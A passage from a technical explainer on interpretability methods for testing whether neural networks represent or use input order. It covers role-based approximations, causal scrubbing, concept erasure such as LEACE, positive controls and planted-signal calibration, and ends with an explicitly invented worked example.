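The sum doesn't depend on the order of the letters, so all 24 orderings of Q M Z C get the same $\hat h$, and the decoder must give them all the same output. If the task is copying, reversing or interleaving (which turns Q M Z C into Q C M Z), that output can be right for at most one ordering. As expected, bag-of-words gave a poor approximation for all three tasks in all four architectures. Bidirectional roles averaged above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 0.973 in the other. The order-free replacement therefore does fail on networks that need order.

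For alphabetising, where bag-of-words worked reasonably well in all four architectures, McCoy and colleagues also tried a sixth scheme, in which a letter's role is its place in the alphabetised list, so that Q is third, M second, Z fourth and C first. These are the average accuracies with the networks' own encodings and with the best replacement:

| Architecture | Own encodings | Best role scheme | Best replacement |
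|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (takes in all letters at once) | 0.973 | alphabetical | 0.979 |
| Recurrent network | above 0.99 | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Transformer | above 0.99 | alphabetical | 0.871 |
| Transformer whose decoder has access to only one vector | above 0.99 | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

### What the remaining gap means

The alphabetical scheme is order-free too, because a letter's alphabetical place depends only on which letters are in the list. In the multilayer perceptrons, this formula scored 0.6 points higher than the networks' own encodings, so their later layers evidently don't need order. The rise also means that the replacement changed at least 0.6% of the answers on average. In the standard transformer, the best of the six formulas was also order-free, but it scored about 12 points below the model's own encodings. The decoder may rely on order, or the encodings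 may hold the letters in a form that none of the formulas captures.

McCoy and colleagues may be right that the advantage of bidirectional roles over bag-of-words in most architectures is a sign of order, but list length could also explain it. The two numbers in a bidirectional role always add up to one less than the length of the list. If a network encodes a letter a little differently in short lists than in long ones, bidirectional roles can capture a difference that bag-of-words misses, even if the network ignores order completely. Wickelroles may have a similar advantage, because a letter's neighbours reveal some of what else is in the list. Using list length as every letter's role would help to separate these explanations, but that scheme was not among the six they tested.

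McCoy and colleagues suggest that where the approximations fall short, the networks may follow a formula of this kind only roughly, or they may follow one whose roles combine linear position, alphabetical position and neighbouring letters.

McCoy and colleagues also warn that a successful scheme may contain more than the network does. Bidirectional roles can imitate a network that only counts from the left, because the formula can learn the same role vector for (1, 2) and (1, 4). So a good bidirectional approximation of an alphabetising network is not evidence that the network stores both counts, or either of them. Finding out what the network contains would require removing parts of the scheme until any further removal lowered the score. They did not do this, since they wanted to know whether any formula of this kind fits.

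A bag-of-words formula contains no order, so its success can't be due to order that the formula added. But the score depends on what the decoder does, so success shows only that the decoder doesn't use order. The original vector $h$ may still contain order that $\hat h$ leaves out and the decoder ignores. A precedence probe trained on the difference $h - \hat h$ would help to check for this.

### Resampling from other orderings

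Resampling replaces each activation with one the network produced on a different ordering of the same letters. Suppose a transformer alphabetises Q M Z C and has one vector per letter after its second layer. The researcher replaces Q's vector with Q's vector from a run on Z Q C M, M's with M's from C Z M Q, Z's with Z's from Z M C Q, and C's with C's from Q C M Z. The letters are all still there, but any record of their positions is now contradictory, with Q and C both second and nothing fourth. If the network still produces C M Q Z for many random choices of orderings, its later layers don't need a consistent record of order.

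As in patching, the replacement vectors have to match letters, not positions. Each letter's vector also has to come from a separate ordering. If all four came from Z Q C M, the network would in effect be running on that list, and the experiment would only retest whether its output is invariant.

This is a special case of the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher states a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes, which determines the inputs that are interchangeable for that part. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, recursively replacing each activation with one from a randomly chosen interchangeable input. If the hypothesis is that the network doesn't use order, all orderings of the same multiset are interchangeable. When a researcher patches only one place at a time, backup copies of the order can preserve the answer. The algorithm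 prevents this by resampling every layer.

The usual score is the share of performance that survives,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{resampled}}}{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $L$ is an average loss. It is 100% if resampling costs nothing and 0% if the network does as badly as it would with randomly shuffled right answers.

One of Redwood Research's own examples shows that a high score can mislead about order. A small transformer judged whether strings of parentheses were balanced. A balanced string must have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, regardless of order, and no parenthesis may close before it opens. Two attention heads seemed to check the numbers, and the hypothesis that they checked nothing else scored 88%. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added that these heads also respond to whether the string starts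 with an opening parenthesis. So the heads did use some information about order, which the 88% score alone would not have revealed.

Poor predictions can also get a high percentage on this scale, because a confident network has a very high loss when the labels are shuffled. The most detailed hypothesis about the parentheses scored 72%, yet its loss was higher than a model would get by assigning the same probability to every string. One of the researchers later wrote that he had thought he knew how to interpret these numbers but was actually confused.

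Average losses can also hide changes. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a follow-up study, tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program was supposed to output whether two bits differ but always returned the first bit. The false hypothesis that it returned the second bit scored 100%, because resampling made some answers worse and others better by the same amount. The study recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs. A commenter on the study suggests also searching for the permitted replacements that do the most damage. For order, that would mean reporting the worst combination of orderings found as well as the average.

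Another program in the study added up four digits. The total is the same in any order, but the program added them one at a time, starting with the first two. Hypotheses with a different order of addition generally scored worse, unless they only swapped the first two digits. Resampling can therefore detect the order of a computation even when the order doesn't affect the result. This only works if the hypothesis describes the intermediate steps. A hypothesis that treats the whole encoder as one step can't distinguish between two sorting algorithms, since both give the same result.

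A network can fail under resampling even if its output is invariant to order. The alphabetiser, for example, subtracts one stored copy of M's place in the input from another. If the two copies are taken from independently chosen orderings of four letters, they differ three quarters of the time, and the network may then give the wrong answer. This failure would show that the computation relies on the two copies matching.

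Sampling activations independently can also make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. Redwood Research warns that if two activations normally vary together, sampling them separately can reduce the variation in their sum, which may improve performance if that variation was harmful noise. The researcher can check for this by repeating the test with both activations taken from the same ordering.

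Language models pose a further problem because most reorderings of a sentence are ungrammatical. Activations from "bit man the dog the" may be unusual for reasons that have little to do with the order of particular words, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret. If performance holds up anyway, that is stronger evidence that the model does not use order. It does not show that the model fails to represent order, because every vector the researcher inserts comes from an actual ordering of the words and may contain a full record of it.

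### Averaging over orderings

Instead of picking one ordering at random, the researcher can average the activations over all of them:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} h(\pi x).$$

Averaging over every ordering of Q M Z C takes 24 runs. For longer lists, a random sample of orderings gives an approximation. The average depends only on the multiset, so it has no information about which ordering the network received.

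Averaging encodings over orderings helps with the gap that DISCOVER left open. If all orderings are equally common, the averaged encoding is the closest vector to $h$, in mean squared error, that depends only on the multiset. Bag-of-words and alphabetical roles can at best match it. If the recurrent network's decoder scores above 0.99 on averaged encodings, then it doesn't need order, and the lower score with bag-of-words was due to the rigidity of the formula.

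If the decoder fails on the averages, this may be because they are unlike anything it normally receives. Suppose one coordinate is 2 when Q comes before M and −2 when M comes first. The average is 0, a value that no list containing both letters produces. A decoder that squares this coordinate gets 4 for either order, so its output doesn't depend on the order, but it gets 0 from the average. Redwood Research object to averaging for a similar reason, that it removes variation the network may rely on even when that variation carries nothing relevant to the answer, and so tests a slightly different network.

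Resampling can help diagnose such a failure because it inserts only vectors that the network produced. If the decoder works with the whole vector from any single ordering but fails with the average, an unnatural average is the likely cause.

If replacing $h$ with its average $\bar h$ changes nothing, this again shows only that the model does not use order. But the distance between $h$ and $\bar h$ is also evidence about whether $h$ contains order. If the distance is zero for every ordering, $h$ contains no information about order. If it is small, order accounts for little of the variation in $h$, though a sensitive decoder could still use it.

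### Erasing order from the activations

Erasure removes one property from the activations and changes the rest as little as possible. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated both steps on what was left until a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

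Any damage to the activations can lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal. These are the results in per cent for four of the six properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
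| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing grammatical relations reduced accuracy by 87 points, but it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. The loss of grammatical information therefore accounts for at most a few points of the drop.

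As another check on whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had probably removed other information too.

The result for phrases is also narrow. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to reproduce its input. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also did the erasing just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

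A later method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), does the erasure in one step and with less damage. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. For any convex loss, such as the log loss of a logistic regression, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its class average. Equal averages are therefore sufficient, because after that replacement the predictor gives the same output for every class, which is a constant guess.

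To erase whether Q comes before M, let $\mu$ be the average of all the vectors, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix (assumed invertible here), and $\delta$ the difference between the average vector for lists with Q first and the average for lists with M first. For two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \delta \, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}.$$

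The fraction measures how far $h$ lies towards one class, after allowing for how much the activations vary in each direction. Subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ makes the two class averages equal. Among all linear edits (with a constant term) that do so, this one changes the activations least on average. It removes a single direction, whereas the older method removed 36 directions to erase the start of a phrase, which is also a yes-or-no property.

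Each list should have a copy with Q and M swapped, as in the precedence probe. Otherwise, lists with Q first might contain more Zs, and the erasure would also remove some information about Z.

Erasing the complete order is much harder than erasing one precedence relation. There are 325 pairs of letters, and if each pair used its own direction, 64 erasures could remove everything in the encoder's 64-number vector, including its information about the letters. Erasure therefore works best as a test of a particular order variable, with random directions as a control. The control matters more in small networks, where a random direction overlaps more with any signal. Removing six random directions from a 64-number vector removes about 9% of a signal's squared size on average, compared with under 1% in BERT.

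### What linear erasure leaves behind

In the earlier example with two numbers $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, Q comes first exactly when they are equal. The average of each number is zero whichever letter comes first. So $\delta$ is zero and LEACE removes nothing, yet a decoder that multiplies $a$ by $b$ still recovers the order perfectly. An unchanged output after this erasure would not be evidence about whether the network uses order.

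*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank examples even when its average is the same for both orders. Suppose a number is 3 in a quarter of the lists with Q first and −1 in the rest, while it is −3 in a quarter of the lists with M first and 1 in the rest. Both averages are zero, so a logistic regression gains nothing from the number. But the rule "negative means Q first" is right 75% of the time, and the next layer of a network could easily apply it.

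Erasing order over all lists together can also leave order information within groups of lists. If a coordinate is 1 when Q comes first in lists with a Z, but −1 when Q comes first in equally many lists without a Z, the values cancel in the overall averages. A decoder that also takes as input whether the list has a Z can still use them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group. For order, each multiset could be a group, if it has enough orderings to estimate its averages.

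Later layers may turn non-linear information into a linear form, for example by computing $a \times b$. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. This catches order that becomes linearly readable between layers, but it can miss order that a single layer both decodes and uses internally. Other methods aim to make the activations statistically independent of the property, which would remove non-linear codes too.

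Erasure can also target a variable other than the one the model uses. In Fadnavis and colleagues' experiment on dates, LEACE and the older method removed directions that were about as far from the four the model's answers depended on as random directions would be. Similarly, if a network processes letter lists using which letters are adjacent, erasing each letter's place from the left might not change its performance.

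If the output doesn't change after erasure, that supports the claim that the network doesn't use a linearly readable form of the erased variable at the layers tested. It doesn't show that order was absent before erasure, and some information about order may remain afterwards. Before interpreting the result, a researcher should train a probe with a hidden layer on the erased activations. If that probe can still predict whether Q came before M, the network may also be able to recover the order.

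## Testing whether the search could have found order

A failed search for order is stronger evidence that order is absent when the test has more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting order that is present. Researchers estimate power with a positive control, a case known to contain order. They can train a second network on a task that requires order, build a network that implements a known algorithm, or add an order signal to the activations of the network under study.

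### Matched networks

The copying network is a natural positive control for the alphabetising network, because it differs only in its task. The researcher runs the complete search on it, with the same probes, number of lists and rule for declaring a result. If the search misses order in the copying network, then failing to find order in the alphabetising network is very little evidence that order is absent there.

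Finding order in one network isn't enough, because networks trained in the same way can end up with different algorithms. If the search finds order in all of $n$ separately trained copying networks, the researcher can be 95% confident that the search's detection rate for such networks is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. This is 0.37 for three networks and 0.74 for ten. Showing a detection rate of at least 0.95 takes 59 networks with no misses.

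Networks that receive only letter counts can't contain order, so they serve as negative controls. If the search finds order in none of 59 such networks, its false-positive rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Untrained recurrent networks are unsuitable as negative controls because their activations can carry order even with random weights.

The copying network is an easy case because it holds all 4.58 bits of order, clearly enough for its decoder to put every letter in the right place. The alphabetising network may hold only a faint trace. A network that alphabetises the list and then adds the letter that came first, turning Q M Z C into C M Q Z Q, would be a closer match because its task requires only 2 bits of order. But its decoder must still be able to read those 2 bits, whereas any order left in the plain alphabetiser need not be readable. The form of the code may also depend on the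 task. McCoy and colleagues' reversing networks encoded positions relative to the right end, so a search tuned on copying networks could fail on a network with another code.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Success on the copying network shows that the network contains order, but not that the search found the right variable in the right place. To check this, the researcher needs a network whose workings are known in advance. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, turns a short program into weights, so the programmer knows which numbers hold each token's position. If a search finds precedence in a part of the network that holds only letter counts, the researcher knows the result is a false positive.

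A search method may succeed on compiled networks but fail on trained ones, because compiled networks tend to keep each variable in its own coordinates, without the overlaps and backup copies that make trained networks hard to search. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow specified algorithms, comes closer to ordinary networks. However, its tasks are still simple, and training a network to follow a neat algorithm may produce neater representations than ordinary training would.

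Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* how a method can fail once variables overlap. They trained single attention heads on artificial data. Each head received 16 vectors, each mixing two hidden variables with a label. A further vector, the query, matched one of the 16 in both hidden variables, and the head had to find that vector and output its label.

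Lee and colleagues generated the variables themselves, so they knew how many dimensions each one had. Their method recovered these numbers when the two variables together had fewer dimensions than the head. Otherwise, the variables shared dimensions and the estimates became unreliable, although heads trained on variables made of +1s and −1s still found the right label 99% of the time. A search for separate subspaces can therefore misdescribe variables that a network is using successfully, and nobody would have noticed the error here without knowing the correct dimensions.

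### An order code already found in language models

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model to serve as its own control. They can instead check whether a new method recovers an order representation that other researchers have already found by intervening on the same model.

The best-studied example concerns texts such as "the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a question about one of the boxes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) examines the vector for the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked whether that box had come first, second, third and so on in the text, a number the paper calls the ordering ID. As the first box's vector was moved along this direction, the model tended to answer with the contents of the second box, then the third, although it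 sometimes repeated or skipped one.

The ordering ID is an order variable distinct from a token's position. When Dai and colleagues shifted the tokens by putting filler words before the text, the values along the ordering ID direction were almost uncorrelated with the size of the shift. A search for absolute position could therefore miss this code completely.

Later studies found ordering IDs in other models with other methods. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one experiment, the answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink. They replaced the final token's vector with one from another story, whose answer was "tea", its first drink. With vectors from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.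 The copied vector must have carried something like "the first drink" and not the word "tea". After layer 56 the model answered "tea", so someone who searched only the last layers would have found the answer but not the order.

In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found subspaces for the ordering ID, usually of two or three dimensions, in attention heads that look up the right box. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between two boxes shifted some of a head's attention from one box to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. A follow-up, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), used texts that state several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B kept one index for the person and another for the kind of fact. Disturbing the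 subspace that held these indices lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

Before reporting that one of these models lacks some kind of order, researchers should show that their method recovers the ordering ID in that model. As with probes, the test should use new words. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates the vectors for a related intervention on half of the entities and tests them on the other half.

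Long lists make a harder control. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, patched activations between texts with 20 groups of items. At the beginning and end of the list, the patched position determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the models also relied on the words themselves. Answers that fitted none of the proposed mechanisms clustered around the patched position, so position information was still present in the middle but imprecise. A researcher can use this to calibrate a search, moving the question from the ends of the list towards the middle to test the search on strong and weak order signals that the model developed in ordinary training.

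Recovering a known code is probably easier than finding an unknown one. Most work on ordering IDs used linear methods, and so found only codes that such methods can detect. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that its own linear interventions may underestimate binding information that is non-linear or spread over several subspaces. The model also uses the ordering ID to answer the question, and order that a model stores without using may look quite different.

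### Planting a signal in the activations

A signal planted in the activations, unlike a label planted in the raw data, can calibrate a search on the same network that is being tested. For the alphabetising network and the question of whether Q comes before M, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Pick a random direction $u$ of length 1 in the 64-dimensional space, and measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it.
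2. Shift each list's vector along $u$, one way if Q comes first and the other way if M does:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,s\,u, \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if Q comes first} \\ -1 & \text{if M comes first.} \end{cases}$$

3. Run the complete search on the shifted vectors, including any choice of layers, probes or settings.
4. Repeat this with many directions and with rising strengths $\alpha$, and record how often the search succeeds at each strength.

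The detection limit is the weakest signal that the search finds reliably, for example in 80% of the repetitions. Suppose the original values along $u$ are normally distributed and unrelated to order or to the rest of $h$. The best guess about which letter came first, based on the shifted value, is then right 54% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, 65% at 0.39 and 84% at 1. A strength of 0.39 corresponds to about 0.1 bit of information. So to claim that the vector carries less than 0.1 bit about order, a researcher should show that the search reliably finds planted signals of about this strength.

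Activation patching and DAS need a signal that also affects the output, and the decoder may not respond to a shift along $u$ at all. To calibrate these methods, the researcher also has to train the decoder to respond to the planted signal, which changes the decoder being tested.

A planted shift along one direction is the easiest signal for a linear probe to find. To rule out other codes, a researcher has to plant those as well, such as two numbers whose product indicates the order, or a code that marks a letter's place by the size of its component.

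### A calibration in a study of training states

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) gives a worked example of planting a signal, although it isn't about order. Truong trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved copies (checkpoints) during training. To see how each checkpoint responded to a disturbance, he tripled the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, for 200 training steps. Then, 500 steps after the checkpoint, he compared the test loss with that of an undisturbed copy.

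Truong then tested whether 15 descriptors summarising each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients helped to match checkpoints from different training runs that respond alike. Adding the descriptors to three standard measurements (the size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss) reduced the mismatch in responses by 16.1%. But when he took the part of the descriptors that the standard measurements couldn't predict and shuffled it between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well, so the test found no clear sign that this part helped.

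To find out what the test could have detected, Truong took the part of the response that the standard measurements couldn't predict and added it to every descriptor at different strengths. At a strength of 1, this planted signal varied as much as the descriptor's own unexplained part. He repeated the whole analysis at each strength, with new shuffled versions for comparison.

| Strength of planted signal | Reduction in mismatch |
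|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 27.2% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% |

At a strength of 0.5, about 20% of the shuffled versions did as well as the planted one. That share fell to 1.6% at a strength of 1 and stayed there at higher strengths, so detection became reliable between 0.5 and 1.

These strengths can't be compared directly with the real descriptors, because planting a signal also increases a descriptor's total variation. If the signal is unrelated to the original descriptor, a strength of 1 raises the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the signal makes up about 0.71 of the new standard deviation. Truong therefore measured the planted and real signals on the same scale. At the point of reliable detection, the planted signal measured 0.710, almost eight times the 0.092 measured for the corresponding component of the real descriptors.

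Truong concludes that insensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result for linear signals of 0.710 or more, and he claims nothing about weaker or non-linear ones. A real signal of 0.092 would be far below what the test can reliably detect, so the calibration shows only that the descriptors don't contain a large component of this kind, not that their small one is useless for matching. The planted signal was also present in all 15 descriptors, and a signal in just one of them might have to be stronger to be detected.

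The study reports one result for each strength, so it shows where detection began on this dataset but not how often the test would succeed on other datasets. A search for order in activations could improve on this with little extra work by planting the signal in many directions.

### Power can differ between layers and models

A single calibration may not apply even to another layer of the same model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features that were active mostly just before a particular token. If such a feature helps the model predict that token, removing it should raise the loss more where the token comes next than elsewhere. The difference was clear for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% for control features that were about equally active but associated with other tokens.

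The other 55% might have had no such effect, or the test might have missed it. As a positive control, the study removed directions that ought to matter for the token, namely those along which a small change in the activations alters the token's score the most. These are the results for two layers in each of two Pythia models:

| Model and layer | Positive control detected | Positive control had the wrong effect | Real features with a detected effect |
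|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

In the larger model, removing the direction often harmed the prediction of the chosen token *less* than predictions elsewhere, including in 93% of cases in layer 8. The manipulation hadn't done what it was supposed to do, so we can learn little about the test from its 7% detection rate. The test detected effects for 42% of the real features in that layer, six times the rate for the supposed positive control. The manipulation may have failed because these directions describe the effect of a very small change, while removing a direction altogether can be a large change.

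The study therefore relies on the positive control only in the smaller model, where the detection rate was 0.90 over both layers. It acknowledges that leaving out the settings where controls failed also tends to leave out low detection rates, because the same score determines whether a control worked and whether the test detected it. A separate check that the manipulation worked would avoid this problem. For a planted order signal, the researcher could confirm that the decoder's output changes with the signal before running the search.

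In a second intervention, the study switched features on in places where they were normally inactive. Of the 222 features that had shown no effect when removed, 100 had an effect when switched on. This test had no matched controls, so some of these effects may be false positives. Still, a null result from removing an order signal doesn't rule out an effect from adding one.

### From power to evidence

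Power determines how much a null result should change someone's mind. A null is evidence for absence to the extent that it is more likely when order is absent than when it is present. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{order absent})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{order present})} = \frac{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}{1 - \text{power}}.$$

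Assume a false-positive rate of 5%. With a power of 0.79, as in layer 4 of the smaller model, the ratio is 0.95/0.21, or about 4.5. With a power of 0.07 it is 0.95/0.93, or 1.02. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Someone who thought absence and presence equally likely would move to an 82% probability of absence in the first case and to 50.5% in the second. (The second figure takes the 0.07 at face value. If the positive control failed, the power is unknown and so is the ratio.)

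A finite number of controls can't establish perfect power, so a measured power of 1.00 doesn't show that the ratio is infinite. The rate of 1.00 in the table came from 110 directions. If they can be treated as independent, the power is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, and the ratio is at least 35.

The word "present" in the formula has to refer to a signal of a particular strength and form. Suppose a search finds strong order signals 95% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time, and its false alarm rate is also 5%. A null result is then 19 times as likely with no signal as with a strong one, but just as likely with a weak signal as with none. If strong and weak signals were equally plausible beforehand, the average power is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.9. A researcher who quotes the 19 should add that it applies to strong signals.

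### Why the ratios don't simply multiply

Two null results from tests with a power of 0.79 each give a ratio of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, only if the tests fail independently of each other. But a linear probe and a linear erasure will both miss a non-linear code, and two probes on the same layer will both miss order in another layer.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that order, if present, has a non-linear form, which both tests would report only as often as they raise false alarms, 5% of the time. For each test to have an overall power of 0.79, it must then find linear codes 97.5% of the time. If the tests are otherwise independent, the ratio for two nulls is

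$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.8 \times 0.025^2 + 0.2 \times 0.95^2} \approx 5.0.$$

The first null result gave a ratio of 4.5, so the second added almost nothing. Further tests of the same kind can't raise the ratio above 5, because in a fifth of the cases where order is present, they are no more likely to find it than if it were absent. A test that can detect non-linear codes would help much more, even if it had less power to detect linear ones.

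In practice, nobody knows the 20%, but a researcher can measure how often all the tests fail together by running them on the same positive controls, including some with non-linear codes or with order in unexpected layers. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the share of these controls in which every test misses the order, not the product of the separate miss rates. The numerator is the share of negative controls in which every test finds no order.

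## Reading the results together

Equal scores on ordered and shuffled sequences have at least six possible explanations, and no single test separates them all. The table shows what each explanation predicts for six tests, including resampling activations from other orderings. "Either" means the explanation fits both outcomes.

| Explanation | New models trained on the raw data | Planted label after preprocessing | Probe on the network | Resampling, ordinary items | Resampling, items where only order gives the answer | Same search on positive controls |
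|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful signal in the data | order doesn't help | learned | either | no change | no such items | order found |
| Inadequate input features | order helps | not learned | chance | no change | no change | order found |
| Available but not learned | order helps | learned | chance, or no better than before training | no change | no change | order found |
| Encoded but unused | either | learned | order found | no change | no change | order found |
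| Used but redundant with another cue | order helps little | learned | order found | little change | answers change | order found |
| Present but missed by the method | either | learned | chance | either | either | order missed |

If resampling leaves the output unchanged on ordinary items, that result is compatible with every row. It puts a limit on how much order affects the output on those items but doesn't explain why the effect is small. A probe at chance may mean that the network never learned to represent order or that the probe missed the representation, and only the positive controls can distinguish the two. Several explanations can also be true at once, as when an alphabetising network encodes order that its task doesn't need.

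A null result in *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) was at least partly due to the probe. The language model Gemma-4-31B chose between two routes through a small graph described in text, and a probe had to identify a step on the route that the model had not chosen. The probe was right about both members of a matched pair 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice was right 19.5% of the time. Later checks showed that the probe's way of representing the candidate answers couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The 2.0% is therefore very weak evidence about what the model represents.

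### A constructed case

The following example and its numbers are invented, but the networks resemble the transformers that McCoy and colleagues trained. One network alphabetises lists of letters, and a matched network copies them. In each, a four-layer encoder turns letter and position embeddings into a vector of 64 numbers for each letter, and a decoder produces the output from these vectors. Rearranging the vectors doesn't affect the decoder's attention, so the order of the letters can affect the output only through the vectors' contents.

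Before looking at any results, the researcher writes a plan covering lists of four different letters and three order variables: place, precedence and adjacency. The sites are the letters' vectors before the first layer and after each of the four layers. To claim that the network doesn't use order at a site, the researcher must show that resampling there changes fewer than 1% of outputs. The probes must be able to detect signals of 0.1 bit.

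The researcher can first run the shuffle test on both networks with all 358,800 lists of four different letters, which consist of 14,950 sets with 24 orderings each. The alphabetising network gets 99.7% of the lists right. Shuffling cannot change this figure because it only rearranges the same full collection of lists, so equal accuracy is not evidence about whether the network represents order. The researcher instead compares the outputs for the 24 orderings of each set. They are identical for 14,538 sets, but in the other 412 at least one ordering gives a different output. Two random orderings of the same letters give different outputs 0.5% of the time. Shuffling the copying network's input lowers its accuracy from 99.9% to 4.2%, or about 1 in 24, when the original list is still counted as the right answer.

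The alphabetising network is thus nearly, but not exactly, invariant to order. The encoder receives different vectors for Q M Z C and M Q Z C, so inadequate input features can't explain the near-invariance. To trace order inside the network, the researcher trains probes to predict a letter's place from its vector, with 25% accuracy expected from guessing, and resamples 20,000 lists at each site, drawing each letter's vector from a separate random ordering.

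| Site | Alphabetiser: probe accuracy | Copier: probe accuracy | Alphabetiser: outputs changed | Copier: outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 12.3% | 99.6% |
| after layer 1 | 98% | 100% | 9.1% | 99.6% |
| after layer 2 | 71% | 100% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| after layer 3 | 25% | 100% | 0.5% | 99.6% |
| after layer 4 | 25% | 100% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

The copier's figures are what we would expect if it depended entirely on the places in the vectors. Each letter has a 1 in 4 chance of keeping its place, so all four keep theirs in 1 of 256 cases.

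The probe finds place in the early layers of the alphabetiser, so the network does represent order, although the last two layers alone would have seemed to show the opposite. The network also uses its position embeddings, since resampling after layer 1 changes 9.1% of outputs. Layer 2 apparently depends on a consistent record of the letters' places. For example, an attention head might count how many other letters come earlier in the alphabet, and use place to leave the letter itself out of the count. Two letters marked with the same place would then disrupt the result.

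After layer 2, the probe still recovers position 71% of the time, but resampling changes only 0.6% of outputs, with a 90% interval from 0.51% to 0.69%. This is below the 1% margin and close to the 0.5% that shuffling the input changes. Since the researcher replaced all four vectors at once, no other copy of the original order could have reached the decoder. The researcher can therefore claim that the model does not use order after layer 2, to within 1% of outputs, but not that order is absent.

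The researcher cannot conclude that order is absent after layer 4, even though the probes for precedence and adjacency also score at chance there. The output differs between orderings in the 412 exceptions, which could not happen if the vectors held no information about order. This information affects too few lists for the probes to detect.

The researcher can still state how large a signal the search would have found. The probes detect a planted linear signal of 0.1 bit in 192 of 200 trials. When the signal lies in the product of two numbers, they detect 0.1 bit in only 58 of 200 trials and 0.3 bit in 171. The search meets the plan's requirement for linear codes but not for this non-linear code, so the researcher has to report both limits.

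Finally, the researcher repeats everything on nine more pairs of networks. In all of them, resampling after layer 2 changes at most 0.8% of the alphabetiser's outputs, with an upper limit of 0.90%. In three of them, the probe still detects place after layer 3. The claim about use therefore covers all ten alphabetisers, but the layer at which order becomes undetectable varies.

### Which tests to run first

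When resources are short, it makes sense to start with cheap tests that could end the investigation. The researcher should first make sure that the model can do the task at all. Sion dropped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, before any probing because it chose the right route in only 9 of 16 cases, and a failed probe on a model that is nearly guessing would be hard to interpret. After that, a sensible sequence is:

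1. Compare what the model receives for two orderings of the same items. If it is always identical, no search is necessary.
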